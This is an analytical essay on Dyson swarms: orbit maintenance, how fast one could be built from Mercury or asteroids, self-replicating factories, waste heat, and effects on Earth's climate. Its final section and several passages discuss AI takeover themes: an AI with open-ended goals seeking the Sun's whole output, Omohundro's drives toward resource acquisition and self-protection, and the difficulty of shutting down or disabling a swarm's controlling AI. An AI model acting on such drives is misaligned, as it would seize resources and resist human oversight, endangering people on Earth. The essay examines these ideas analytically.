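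A collector can correct its course without fuel by tilting or changing its reflectivity to use the pressure of sunlight. Lacki calculates that even a structure weighing a tonne per square metre could change its speed by up to 140 metres per second every thousand years at Earth's distance from the Sun. Correcting an orbit that is 1 percent out of round takes about 300 metres per second, and Jupiter needs tens of thousands of years to disturb an orbit that much. Passing collectors could also connect with tethers and swing apart on new paths. The energy and fuel needed for steering therefore seem manageable, even for a full swarm. The difficult part is keeping the navigation, communication and repair systems working everywhere, all the time.

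Avoiding collisions is much easier in a 1 percent swarm. Suppose one collector at Earth's distance breaks down and stops steering. In a full swarm with crossing orbits, it would hit another collector within 58 days on average unless the others dodged it or something removed it. In a 1 percent swarm, the average would be 16 years. A 1 percent swarm would also have a hundredth as many collectors that could break down, so it would have one ten-thousandth as many dangerous encounters overall.

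The smaller swarm can also use an arrangement that a full swarm cannot, because a full swarm needs orbits at every tilt. Collectors with a combined area of 1 percent of the sphere could all orbit within about a degree of the same plane, though they would lose perhaps a quarter of the light by shading one another. Packing them together makes encounters more frequent, but moving almost in step makes them rarer by the same factor, so the average wait is still about 16 years. But the collectors would meet at no more than about one kilometre per second, and by Lacki's formula, debris would add very little to the destruction at such speeds. Losing the swarm would take more than a decade instead of seven or eight months.

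A builder could reduce the upkeep by removing whatever disturbs the orbits. Lacki estimates that taking apart a planet like Earth would take a few days of the Sun's output and that ejecting one like Jupiter would take decades of it. Using the planets as building material would remove them and supply the swarm. But passing stars would still disturb the swarm very slowly, and a heavy swarm's own gravity would disturb it too. A swarm of habitats weighing a tonne per square metre, for example, would have about 47 times Earth's mass and would upset its own orbits within millennia.

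Whoever builds a dense swarm therefore has to maintain and steer it for as long as they want the power. Lacki suggests that self-replicating machines could do the work, turning wreckage into new collectors. Even they would lose some material, since sunlight blows the finest dust out of the system, and over millions of years they might evolve to neglect the swarm. An AI in charge of a full swarm could not shut itself down after construction unless another system took over the steering. If several companies or states owned the collectors, they would have to agree on whose collectors move to avoid a collision. Anyone who disabled the controller of a full swarm with crossing orbits would have to take over the steering almost immediately, because collisions could destroy the swarm within days.

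## How quickly could one be built?

The best-known estimate for building a full Dyson sphere is about 31 years, from Armstrong and Sandberg, who considered using the Sun's output to launch probes to other galaxies. In their model, solar collectors power machinery that mines Mercury, and the mined material is made into more collectors. Without that feedback, the initial equipment would need more than 100 trillion years to launch enough material.

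### Taking Mercury apart

The builder begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. The work then goes round in a cycle:

1. The collectors turn a third of the sunlight they catch into power that reaches Mercury.
2. A tenth of that power throws material off the planet, for example with mass drivers, which are long electromagnetic launchers. The rest goes into mining and refining or is lost.
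3. Half of the planet's material turns out to be suitable for collectors.
4. Making the collectors and moving them into the right orbits takes five years.
5. The new collectors beam their power back to Mercury, and the digging speeds up.

At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square metre of collector catches about 9,000 watts and delivers 3,000, of which 300 go into launching material. Launching a kilogram from Mercury takes about 9 megajoules, so each square metre can launch 2.9 kilograms a day. A new square metre weighs 3.92 kilograms but uses up 7.84 kilograms of planet, because half the material is useless. The collector needs about 2.7 days to launch enough material for another like itself. This is its energy payback time, the time it must run to return the energy spent on making and placing it. If the builder leaves the useless half on the ground, the payback time is 1.4 days.

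Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. Repeating the calculation with an energy payback time of 1.4 days gives almost the same answer, and 2.7 days gives about 36 years. In either case, the sphere is not complete until five years after the last launch, when the last collectors reach their orbits.

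In the model, the swarm doubles much faster than once every five years, though people sometimes mistake the five-year delay for the doubling time. While the builder waits for the first new collectors, the seed array launches enough material for 670 to 1,350 times its own area, depending on the payback time. The cycles later overlap, and the swarm doubles about every eight months. The full sphere is 4 × 10^16 times as large as the seed array, so reaching it takes about 55 doublings, which would take 276 years at five years each.

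Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the details hardly matter as long as the feedback works. This is true of the seed, because starting with a thousandth of the area would add only about six years. The delay and the payback time matter more. Cutting the delay from five years to one would bring the total below nine years. Keeping the five-year delay but raising the payback time to one year would increase the total to about 142 years. That is still very quick for a project of this size, but it would give opponents several generations to respond instead of one.

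### The machines that the model gets for free

In this model, only the collectors take material and time to build. Miners, refineries, mass drivers and spare parts are available whenever they are needed. Even the seed requires much more than solar panels. Its launching power is 300 megawatts, enough to throw 33 kilograms off the planet every second, so the builder needs a mine that can supply a million tonnes a year from the first day. Near the end, the machinery has to launch a mass equal to Earth's oceans about every three days.

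The Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) reports earlier research finding that a chemical plant on the Moon could process at least 40 times its own mass in a year. At that rate, the refineries needed for the final rush would have a little over 1 percent of Mercury's mass, which the planet could easily supply. The difficulty is that the refineries, and everything that builds and repairs them, would also have to double every eight months.

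Armstrong and Sandberg defend their assumptions with the example of a small mine on Mercury that launches material to a factory in orbit. They think a major government could already set one up, though it would be expensive and nobody is likely to try. Their model is a fully automated version of that mine, and they assume that machines can eventually perform any task people can. Sandberg has since said that the problem that troubles him most is working out how many of each machine to build at each moment, rather than the energy supply or the waste heat.

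Smith's plan for a swarm around Mars shows how much this machinery can matter, because he does count the launchers. Robots, with some human help, would dig up Martian crust and turn it into folding mirrors 20 metres wide, each weighing 290 kilograms with its electronics. The mirrors would orbit Mars and reflect sunlight to power stations on the ground, which would beam electricity to Earth. Matching humanity's energy use in 2019 would take 5.5 billion mirrors. (Between 0.74 and 2.77 percent of the light that hits them would arrive on Earth as electricity, which explains the odd percentages in Smith's abstract.)

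A single mass driver in Smith's model launches one mirror every five seconds. At that rate, 5.5 billion launches take more than 870 years, however much energy is available, so his first simulations, which covered 125 years, never reached the target. He then added one mass driver a year. The swarm reached its target in 47 years with 90 percent of the power going back into construction, and in 83 years with 50 percent.

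Adding one driver a year raises the launch rate by the same amount each year. Smith calls this growth exponential, but it is linear, which is much slower. Even if the mirrors took no time or energy to make, the launches alone would take about 42 years, so his 47-year estimate mostly reflects the choice to add one driver a year. If the factories could build drivers in proportion to their own size, the estimate would be quite different.

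He is also much less optimistic about energy. He allows a trillion joules for each mirror, including its share of the growing infrastructure, though he admits this is his least certain number. That is nearly 40 times as much energy per kilogram launched as Armstrong and Sandberg allow. A mirror would supply about 18 kilowatts on Mars, so it would take about 1.8 years to supply as much energy as it required. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate a few days. Much of the difference comes from his larger energy allowance per kilogram, and most of the rest comes from the weaker sunlight at Mars.

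Two problems in Smith's plan could be fixed with a higher orbit and a later start. He puts the mirrors 55 kilometres above Mars, where drag from the thin atmosphere would bring down such large, light objects almost at once. He also expected the first large spacecraft to land on Mars in 2024, which didn't happen. But the finished swarm would catch only two or three trillionths of the Sun's light, so his estimate of 47 years is for a far smaller project than Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate of 31.

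### Mercury would overheat

Machinery that uses power on Mercury also heats the planet. The launched material carries away some of the energy, but the rest becomes waste heat, and Mercury can lose heat only by radiating it. Like a shell around the Sun, the planet heats up until it radiates as much power as it takes in. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post by thequantummilkman, applies this energy balance to the 31-year model. If the Sun's entire output became heat on Mercury, the surface would reach about 97,000 K.

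The model never quite reaches that extreme. Collectors launched in the final five years are not yet working when the last of Mercury leaves, so the planet receives at most about 10^24 watts, less than 1 percent of the Sun's output. Even this would heat the surface to roughly 20,000 K, more than three times the temperature of the Sun's surface. Rock and iron melt at around 2,000 K and boil at around 3,000 K. Tantalum hafnium carbide, which thequantummilkman gives as the material with the highest melting point, melts at about 4,000 K.

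If the builder keeps Mercury's surface at 1,000 K, which would already be hard on machinery, the planet can radiate 4.2 × 10^18 watts. The swarm in the model can deliver that much power after about 21 years, and from then on more collectors don't speed up the digging. The remaining time depends on how much waste heat the builder leaves on the planet for each joule that goes into launching. The table shows how long the digging would take if heat were the only limit.

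| Waste heat per joule of launch energy | All of Mercury | Full sphere of thin film | 1 percent swarm at 3.92 kg/m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 J (90 percent efficient launcher, refining done elsewhere) | 2,500 years | 2.5 years | 12 years |
| 1 J (50 percent efficient launcher, refining done elsewhere) | 22,000 years | 22 years | 110 years |
| 9 J (Armstrong and Sandberg's energy split, all on the surface) | 200,000 years | 200 years | 1,000 years |

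These times don't get shorter as the planet shrinks, because the energy needed to launch each kilogram and the surface area that radiates the heat fall in the same proportion. Doubling the surface temperature would allow 16 times the power, but at 2,000 K the ground would start to melt.

The heat objection therefore rules out taking Mercury apart in 31 years with machinery on its surface. It is a much weaker objection to building a Dyson sphere quickly, because thin film for a full sphere needs only 0.1 percent of Mercury's mass, though real collectors would be heavier. Heat would barely limit a small swarm. Digging up enough material to cover a millionth of a full sphere would take about five weeks at the heavier density, even if all the waste heat stayed on Mercury.

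### Can the power reach Mercury at all?

Some readers of Armstrong and Sandberg's paper have objected, more basically, that nobody could deliver so much power to such a small target. Mirrors and lenses cannot make sunlight more intense than it is at the Sun's surface. If they could, they would heat an object until it was hotter than the Sun, and an engine running between the two would produce work from nothing. Mirrors could therefore deliver to Mercury at most what it would receive if the Sun's surface surrounded it on every side, which is about 5 × 10^21 watts, some 200 times less than the model needs at its peak.

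Sandberg replied that the collectors would turn sunlight into electricity and beam it to Mercury, perhaps as microwaves, rather than aim mirrors at the planet. This answers the objection, because the limit applies to light as it comes from a hot object, and electricity can drive a laser or microwave beam of almost any intensity. The conversion loses some energy as heat, which the collectors radiate away in orbit. Laboratories already use ordinary electric power to make small samples hotter than the Sun's surface. But Sandberg's reply covers only how to get the power to Mercury, and the builder still has to remove the heat produced when machines there use it.

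### Getting round the heat

The most promising remedy is to do as little as possible on the planet. If the builder launches raw rock and refines it in orbit, Mercury has to absorb only the waste heat from digging and launching. Armstrong and Sandberg cite designs for electromagnetic launchers that could in theory be nearly 100 percent efficient, although they assume only 50 percent for the launchers that send out their probes. The refineries would still need radiators, but there is room for them in orbit.

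Radiators above Mercury's surface are harder to build because they have to be held up against its gravity. thequantummilkman suggests hanging them from orbital rings, which are hypothetical bands of fast-moving material around a planet that could support platforms. To shed 10^24 watts at 1,000 K, the radiators would need about 120,000 times the area of Mercury's surface, even if they radiated from both faces.

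The blogger also suggests tossing rock a few hundred metres up for a passing satellite to scoop up. Most of the waste heat would then end up in the satellite, though nobody has worked out how large the scoop would need to be to survive the impact. Storing the heat inside the planet looks hopeless. Heat moves through rock very slowly, and even if it could spread evenly, 10^24 watts would raise Mercury's average temperature by about 500 degrees a day.

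The builder could also mine asteroids. Their gravity is weak, and together they have far more surface for their mass than a planet, so they shed heat more easily. thequantummilkman proposes starting at Mercury and switching to asteroids once the planet is as hot as the machinery can withstand. The asteroid belt contains about 2.4 × 10^21 kilograms, which is less than 1 percent of Mercury's mass but seven times what a full sphere of thin film would need. Sunlight in the belt is roughly 50 times weaker than at Mercury, so an industry that started there would grow slowly unless it received power from elsewhere. The finished collectors could travel inwards using the pressure of sunlight.

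Sandberg has moved in the same direction. He now prefers very light foil held up by sunlight, which he says would leave Mercury intact and use only the largest asteroids. This makes the heat problem much smaller, but it would still require machines that can build more machines.

### Machines that build machines

A self-replicating industry consists of machines that mine and refine raw materials and build more machines like themselves, without human labour. The idea sounds paradoxical to some people because a machine that copies itself seems to need a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on for ever.

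In the mid-twentieth century, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. He imagined a machine floating among spare parts, with its instructions on a tape. The machine follows the tape to assemble a second machine from the parts. It then copies the tape without interpreting it and gives the copy to the new machine. Because the machine uses the tape both as instructions and as something to copy, the tape doesn't have to describe itself. Living cells use DNA in much the same way.

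Von Neumann's machine uses ready-made parts, but a factory on another world would have only rock and sunlight. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a design for such a factory from a 1980 NASA summer study. The "seed" factory would land on the Moon and grow by using local material. Its 100 tons would include 12 tons of paving robots to prepare the site and 4.4 tons of mining robots, and the designers aimed for one copy a year.

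Freitas and Gilbreath identify the main difficulty as closure, which is a factory's ability to supply itself with every material, part and assembly technique it needs. The study proposed repeatedly listing what the factory needs, finding what it cannot make and changing the design. It argued that closure was plausible but did not demonstrate it. That would have required listing every part, down to the screws and washers, and showing that the factory could make each one in the right quantity.

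Closure matters far more for a Dyson sphere than for a base on the Moon. A lunar factory that makes nearly all of its own parts is very useful, because Earth can send the rest. But if 0.01% of the mass of a full thin-film sphere had to come from Earth, Earth would have to ship 33 trillion tonnes. Smith's plan has this weakness because it relies on deliveries of scarce materials whenever Earth and Mars line up, roughly every two years. A large swarm needs an industry that can make everything it needs, including computer chips.

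The Space Studies Institute's review describes a smaller lunar installation of 37 tons. In 90 days, its six-ton processing plant could handle 60 tons of material, enough for a machine shop to build another mass driver, processing plant and machine shop. The main solid products, aluminium, iron and silicon, would total only 23 tons, so the installation could not easily copy all of itself in that time.

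A journal summary of the NASA study, also titled *Advanced automation for space missions*, assessed the technologies engineers would have to develop to make such projects feasible by the end of the twentieth century. More than 25 years after that date, nobody has built a factory that can copy itself from raw materials.

In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), Alex Ellery calls self-replicating machines a near-term capability, though he supports this mostly with his own earlier papers. Ellery is an engineer at a research centre for self-replication at Carleton University in Canada. He expects large machines to come before microscopic ones. He also thinks the machines will need AI suited to acting in the physical world, and doubts that language models are the right basis for it.

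In an earlier paper, *Are self replicating machines feasible* (2016), Ellery calculated how self-replication could lower costs. He assumed that landing a kilogram on the Moon costs $2 million, so a one-tonne seed factory costs $2 billion. If each machine makes two copies per generation, there are 1,000 machines in under seven generations and a million in under 13. Spread over a million machines, the launch cost falls to $2 per kilogram. This figure excludes the cost of designing the seed and depends on the copies needing nothing further from Earth. But it shows why the expensive step is getting a complete seed to work, and why a builder wouldn't need a large share of the world's economy to begin.

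Ellery also answers the worry that copying errors would build up until the machines stopped working. Digital instructions can include codes that detect and correct errors, and careful measurement can keep parts within tolerance. He also suggests limiting the number of generations, much as many living cells can divide only a limited number of times. This would cap the size of the industry. If one-tonne machines each made two copies per generation for 20 generations, their total mass would be about 3.5 × 10^12 kilograms, a hundredth of the mass needed for a thin-film swarm that intercepts one-millionth of the Sun's output.

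### How fast could such an industry double?

Once a builder has a working seed, the doubling time matters more than almost anything else. Growing from 100 tons to the mass of a 1 percent swarm of thin film takes about 45 doublings. Growing to half of Mercury's mass, which is 50,000 times as much, takes only about 60.

Published doubling times range from centuries to days. The slowest comes from an interstellar probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980, whose 500-ton replicator would take 500 years to copy itself. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that it would take that long mainly because it had to gather fuel for the probe's fusion engines. A solar-powered factory would not need this fuel, so the probe is a poor guide to how fast a swarm could grow.

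Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, make the case for much faster growth in *The industrial explosion* (2025). They describe three stages for industry on Earth. First, AI that directs human workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and fully automated factories could copy themselves about once a year using today's physical technology, if AI handled all the planning and design. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar base this last stage on experience curves, which track how production improves as total output grows, and on how quickly small organisms multiply.

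Readers have objected that some of these assumptions are too cautious. One asked why the fastest organisms should set a limit on speed, since evolution may not have found the best possible design. David Manheim argued that the treatment of AI-directed workers assumes too little difference between ordinary workers and the best ones, so it may underestimate what good direction could achieve.

The comparison with organisms can also make rapid copying look too easy. Biology shows that it is possible, but not that machines could do it on Mercury. Grass can double its mass in about a month, but it grows where air, water and soil already supply what it needs in convenient forms. A factory on Mercury would have to extract its materials from rock and make its own electronics.

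Present-day robot production grows more slowly. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds an average doubling time of about three years across all types. Humanoid robot production has been doubling every six months, but from a small base, with about 16,000 made in 2025. High-precision reducers, the gear units in their joints, currently limit production to roughly 500,000 a year. At the recent pace, manufacturers would reach that limit in about two and a half years, although Epoch AI expects it to rise as suppliers respond. People still build these robots, so the figures don't measure self-replication, but the reducer limit illustrates a closure problem, in which one difficult part can limit production of the whole machine.

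The next table applies constant doubling times to a 100-ton seed. It ignores heat, travel time and shortages of particular materials.

| Doubling time | Basis | 1 percent swarm of thin film | Half of Mercury's mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 years | Freitas's interstellar probe | 22,500 years | 30,000 years |
| 3 years | Average growth in robot production, from Epoch AI | 135 years | 180 years |
| 1 year | Automated factories in *The industrial explosion* | 45 years | 60 years |
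| 90 days | Lunar workshop described by the Space Studies Institute | 11 years | 15 years |
| 1 week | Microscopic machines in *The industrial explosion* | 10 months | 14 months |

The one-year row seems the most useful for thinking about an advanced AI, because it relies on familiar kinds of machinery. It still assumes complete closure, which nobody has achieved, and applies a growth rate worked out for Earth to a much harsher place. If those assumptions hold, a 1 percent swarm takes decades, even without microscopic machines. Those decades begin only once a complete seed is working, and nobody can tell from these studies when that will be.

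In the bottom row, the factories are no longer the slowest part of the project. With Mercury's surface held at 1,000 K, digging up enough material for a 1 percent swarm of thin film would take between nine days and two years, depending on the waste heat. Mercury takes 88 days to orbit the Sun, so spreading the collectors over their orbits would probably take months. Growing a 1 percent swarm to a full one would take fewer than seven doublings, or less than seven weeks at one doubling a week, if heat and travel didn't slow the work down.

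## What would a swarm do to Earth?

A swarm's effect on Earth depends mostly on whether the collectors are inside or outside Earth's orbit. Collectors closer to the Sun would reduce the sunlight reaching Earth, while those farther out wouldn't block it but would send heat back towards the planet. Mirrors and heat engines need the least material close to the Sun, so a swarm inside Earth's orbit seems more likely.

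### Collectors closer to the Sun than Earth

Suppose a complete swarm surrounds the Sun at Mercury's distance and uses the power where it collects it. *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026) notes that a full sphere gives off its star's whole output as heat, whatever the sphere's size. If the heat spreads out evenly, Earth receives about 1,360 watts per square metre, the same as now.

The swarm would change the wavelength of the energy reaching Earth. At about 630 K, it would radiate most strongly at around 4.6 microns, in the infrared. An object has to reach roughly 800 K before people can see it glow, so a disc 46 degrees across that gave off heat but no visible light would replace the Sun in the sky. Plants need wavelengths between about 0.4 and 0.7 microns, and less than a ten-billionth of the swarm's heat would fall in that range. Photosynthesis would stop, and almost everything that depends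 on it would starve.

It is harder to say how cold the dark Earth would be. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use a simple energy balance that helps here:

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

The left side is the average heat each square metre of the planet gains. S is the sunlight arriving at Earth's distance, A is the share the planet reflects (about 0.3), and Q is any extra heat released at the surface. The right side is the heat that escapes to space from a surface at temperature T, where τ accounts for the heat the atmosphere sends back down. For today's average of 15 °C, τ is about 0.61.

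Heat from a swarm would alter Earth's energy balance in two opposing ways. Clouds, snow and ice reflect much less infrared than visible light, so Earth would absorb more of what arrived. But the air would absorb much of it before it reached the ground. The greenhouse effect keeps the surface warm because sunlight passes through the air more easily than outgoing heat does, and for heat from the swarm that difference would be smaller or absent.

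If Earth absorbed all of the swarm's infrared, and the atmosphere blocked it as well as it blocks Earth's own heat, the surface would average about 5 °C. If Earth still reflected 30 percent of the infrared, the average would be about −18 °C. If most of the infrared reached the ground, Earth could end up warmer than it is today. Choosing between these figures would require a proper climate model, but an Earth in total darkness could plausibly keep liquid oceans, at least in the tropics.

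### When Earth would freeze

Earth would freeze if the swarm's heat went somewhere else. That could happen if the builder sent most of the energy away as laser beams or turned it into matter.

A builder could also spend a few centuries storing a great deal of energy. Dyson's plan to take Jupiter apart would need 800 years of the Sun's output, much of which would go into lifting material against Jupiter's gravity instead of becoming heat. Taking Mercury apart would store only about 80 minutes of the Sun's output.

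Earth could also freeze because of the direction the radiators faced, even if nobody intended it. A flat panel sends no heat along its own plane, so if all the radiators faced north and south, perpendicular to the plane in which the planets orbit, very little heat would reach Earth.

With no heat from the Sun or the swarm, the air would at first cool by about 2 degrees a day. The oceans would take much longer to freeze. Freezing them completely would require removing about 5 × 10^26 joules, which would take more than a century at Earth's present rate of heat loss, and a layer of ice would slow the process further. Eventually, almost all the surface's heat would come from radioactive elements inside Earth, which Balbi and Lingam estimate would supply about 0.074 watts per square metre. That would keep the surface at about 34 K, or −239 °C, which is cold enough to freeze most of the air.

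These differences explain why estimates on forums conflict. *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?* was prompted by the question of how badly Earth would fare if a moderately "nice" AI left it alone but turned the rest of the solar system into a Dyson sphere. Several answers to questions like this have circulated, and each depends on a different assumption:

- Earth freezes solid. This is right if the swarm's heat never reaches it.
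- Earth cools to an average of −60 °C. This estimate takes Armstrong and Sandberg's efficiency of one-third and assumes that the useful third of the energy never turns into heat. Even then, the energy balance gives something between −13 and −43 °C. If the swarm uses the power on the spot, the missing third becomes heat as well and there is no such cooling.
- Earth loses about a fifth of its sunlight. This assumes that the builder turns Mercury into a belt of collectors a metre thick. Mercury could make only a fifth of the belt needed to block Earth's light completely. With collectors half a millimetre thick, it could make far more than enough.
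- Earth cooks. This applies to a complete shell outside Earth's orbit.

### Collectors farther out than Earth

A shell outside Earth's orbit would let sunlight reach the planet as usual, but the warm shell would also radiate heat toward Earth from every direction, day and night.

*Dyson Spheres around White Dwarfs* (2015) explains that Earth radiates from a surface four times as large as the disc that catches its sunlight, whereas a shell radiates from an area equal to the area that catches the light. A shell at Earth's distance is therefore much hotter than Earth. Inside a dark shell with a radius of R astronomical units, every square metre of Earth's surface would receive about 1,360/R² watts from the walls, compared with an average of 340 watts of sunlight.

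Peters, a solar energy researcher at Forschungszentrum Jülich in Germany, studied how a sphere made of solar cells would affect Earth in a 2025 paper. He found that only a sphere larger than Earth's orbit could keep its cells cool enough to work while letting life on Earth continue. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports his estimate that a complete swarm would warm Earth by 140 K.

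That figure fits a shell just outside Earth's orbit. Its walls would add four times as much heat as Earth receives on average from sunlight, bringing the total to five times the present level. Temperature depends on the fourth root of the heat received, so it would rise by half. A perfectly dark planet at Earth's distance would warm from about 278 K to 416 K, a rise of 138 degrees.

A larger shell would do less damage, but the heating falls slowly as the shell grows. A complete shell at 2.13 AU would still send Earth about 300 watts per square metre, more than the 238 watts of sunlight that Earth now absorbs. The warming would be roughly 45 to 65 degrees, and even blocking all sunlight would not bring Earth's heat supply back down to its present level. To keep the warming to 3 degrees, the shell would have to be about ten times as far from the Sun as Earth is, near Saturn's orbit, where it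 would have more than 600 times the area of a sphere at Mercury's distance.

Peters therefore proposes covering only 22 percent of a sphere at 2.13 AU, which would warm Earth by less than 3 degrees. pv magazine quotes him comparing this warming with the course Earth is already on. But he says the planet would still need some system to control its temperature.

The amount of warming seems to depend on which way the collectors shed their heat. If they radiated equally from both faces, a swarm of this size would warm Earth by about 5 to 8 degrees. To keep the warming under 3 degrees, they would have to send most of their heat outwards. Peters's design should help, because the black coating is on the outer side of the cells. A partial swarm, unlike a complete shell, also has gaps through which heat can escape.

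### What it would cost to leave Earth its light

Earth receives only 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output, but a swarm at Mercury's distance would have to let through much more than that because the Sun is a disc, not a point. Each place on Earth gets light from the whole disc, so the builder would have to keep every straight line between the Sun and Earth clear. These lines form a cone that narrows from the width of the Sun to the width of Earth. At Mercury's distance, the cone is still about 860,000 kilometres across, or 67 times as wide as Earth.

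A window that size covers 1.4 × 10^-5 of the sphere's surface. It lets out about 30,000 times as much light as Earth receives, and nearly all of that light misses the planet.

The window also has to follow Earth around the Sun. The simplest way is to leave a permanent gap all the way round, which would take up 0.74 percent of the sphere. But this works only for collectors that hover or that sunlight holds in planes parallel to Earth's orbit. The plane of an ordinary orbit always passes through the Sun, so a collector on a tilted orbit crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice per orbit.

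Orbiting collectors would need to turn edge-on whenever they passed between Earth and the Sun. Each crossing would take a few hours at most orbital tilts, and an average collector in a full swarm would have to do it about once every 30 years. A broken collector that couldn't turn would block only its own small share of the light.

Collectors beyond Earth could catch most of the light that passes it, which in principle would bring the loss close to the 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output that Earth itself intercepts. But this would be a poor use of material, because a belt just outside Earth's orbit would need about a tenth as much area as the whole inner sphere to recover the 0.74 percent that leaves through a permanent gap. The belt's waste heat would also warm Earth.

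Another option is to close the window and light the planet artificially. Ordinary mirrors at Mercury's distance would need about as much area as the window, because reflected sunlight spreads out. The beam from even a small mirror would be more than 2 million kilometres across at Earth. Lasers could produce a much narrower beam. If the swarm turned a third of the sunlight into electricity and the lasers turned half of that into light, replacing all of Earth's sunlight would take 2.7 × 10^-9 of the Sun's output.

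| How Earth gets its light | Share of the Sun's output given up | Equivalent in sunlight per year |
|---|---|---|
| Only the light that strikes Earth gets through | 4.5 × 10^-10 | 0.014 seconds |
| Lasers replace sunlight | 2.7 × 10^-9 | 0.09 seconds |
| A window follows Earth | 1.4 × 10^-5 | 7 minutes |
| A gap stays open all the way round | 0.74 percent | 2.7 days |

All four are small, but that doesn't settle whether an AI would accept even the smallest. The table also leaves out a problem that would kill most life on Earth if the builder ignored it.

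Earth would receive all its normal sunlight through the window. The rest of the swarm would still radiate heat, and if it did so evenly, Earth would receive another 1,360 watts per square metre as infrared. This would double the energy Earth receives and warm it by about 50 to 70 degrees. Replacing all the sunlight with lasers would cause the same problem.

This need not take many resources either. The collectors could keep their radiators turned away from Earth, or the builder could put up a shield. Balbi and Lingam list sunshades in space among the ways a civilisation might cool its planet. This one would be a ring-shaped mirror with a hole in the middle for sunlight. At 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, it would have to be about 1.3 million kilometres wide to hide the whole swarm, but its area would be only about 0.003 percent of the swarm's. It would need steering for as long as the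 swarm lasted.

### Partial swarms

Collectors spread evenly around the Sun at Mercury's distance would block the same share of Earth's sunlight as of the Sun's total output. The table gives the effect on Earth's temperature in two extreme cases. In one, none of the swarm's heat reaches Earth. In the other, Earth keeps all its sunlight and also receives its share of the heat.

| Covering fraction | Average loss of sunlight | Change if no swarm heat reaches Earth | Change if Earth gets full sunlight and swarm heat |
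|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percent | 0.01 percent | −0.007 °C | about +0.01 °C |
| 1 percent | 1 percent | −0.7 °C | +0.6 to +1 °C |
| 10 percent | 10 percent | −7 °C | +6 to +10 °C |

These figures leave out feedbacks, such as spreading ice that reflects more sunlight, which could make the real changes much larger. If the builder took no special care and both the shade and the heat spread evenly, their effects would largely cancel. A 1 percent swarm would then change Earth's average temperature by less than half a degree, though plants would have 1 percent less light.

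Dimming of 0.01 percent is about a tenth of the Sun's normal variation over its 11-year cycle. But if the swarm kept doubling every eight months, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's model, it would grow from 0.01 percent to 1 percent coverage in about four and a half years, and to full coverage in another four and a half.

Averages can also mislead, because Earth's shading depends more on where the collectors are than on how many there are. A 1 percent swarm could form a narrow ring at Mercury's distance from the Sun, and it would collect the same amount of power whatever its tilt. If the ring lay in the plane of Earth's orbit, it could block most of Earth's sunlight all year. If it lay in the plane of Mercury's orbit, which is tilted 7 degrees from Earth's, it would shade Earth for about 17 days twice a year. A ring that passed over the Sun's poles would shade Earth for only about two days at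 a time.

Mercury's orbital plane is an obvious place to start building, since the material is already moving in it. Earth crosses that plane twice a year, so a careless builder might cause two long eclipses a year well before the swarm had much effect on the average sunlight reaching Earth.

A disc 27,000 kilometres wide, placed between Earth and the Sun 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, could leave the whole planet in the dark while covering only two-billionths of the sky as seen from the Sun. Yet a swarm that covered more than 99.99 percent of that sky could leave Earth's daylight untouched. The covering fraction alone is therefore almost no help in predicting whether people on Earth would survive.

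### Heat released on Earth itself

Power used on Earth warms the planet even if nothing blocks the Sun, which is the main subject of Balbi and Lingam's paper. Humanity's energy use now releases about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre of Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts of warming from greenhouse gases. If energy use kept growing, this heat would become a serious problem, even if the energy came from sources that emit no carbon dioxide.

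Balbi and Lingam use two danger levels for warming. The first is a rapid warming of 6 degrees, which some ecological models suggest could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. The second is around 42 degrees, when Earth would approach a "moist greenhouse", a state in which a planet can lose much of its water to space. They calculate from an energy balance that reaching the first level takes about 20 watts per square metre, or 10^16 watts in total, roughly 500 times present human energy use. The second takes about 4,400 times present use.

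They calculate that a civilisation whose energy use grows by 1 percent a year would pass both levels within about 1,000 years of starting to industrialise. Their model is crude, but it matches more detailed work reasonably well. It predicts 0.36 degrees of warming from the heat that heavily industrialised regions might release by 2100, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 in climate simulations.

Solar panels on the ground add less heat to Earth than a reactor supplying the same power, because most of the sunlight they use would have warmed the planet anyway. Even perfectly black panels add only about 30 percent as much. But ground panels can't collect more sunlight than reaches Earth, and all the power beamed down from a swarm would be added heat.

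The warming from Smith's plan to send Earth 18.5 terawatts would be harmless, at about a hundredth of a degree. But a swarm that covered one-millionth of the sky would produce about 13,000 times as much usable power as it would take to warm Earth by 6 degrees, so nearly all of that power would have to stay in space.

The limit could also matter before any swarm existed. Davidson and Hadshar think a fully automated industry might double once a year. If one started at humanity's present power use, grew at that rate and stayed on Earth, it would reach the 6-degree level in about nine years, long before it could build enough collectors to dim the Sun.

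## Would an AI with open-ended goals want the Sun's whole output?

An AI with an open-ended goal has a reason to capture more of the Sun's light, nearly all of which now goes unused. "Wanting" here means only that the AI reliably picks the actions it predicts will achieve more of its goal, whether or not it has feelings.

People who expect an AI to capture the Sun's whole output mostly argue about what an AI with an open-ended goal would do, while their critics mostly question whether to expect an AI to have such a goal. So they disagree less about logic than it first appears, and more about what kind of goals training produces.

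### Why almost any goal might call for energy

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that nearly all advanced AI systems would try to acquire resources and use them efficiently, even if their goals looked harmless. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He reasoned that a system pursuing a goal would improve itself, and in doing so would come to represent its goal as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. It would then act roughly like the rational agent in economics textbooks, choosing whatever raises the expected number. Such an agent would protect itself from harm and gather whatever helps it raise that number.

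*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds another reason for an AI to spread out. A system with copies of itself in many places loses less when one is destroyed, so it might want industry across the solar system for safety as well as energy.

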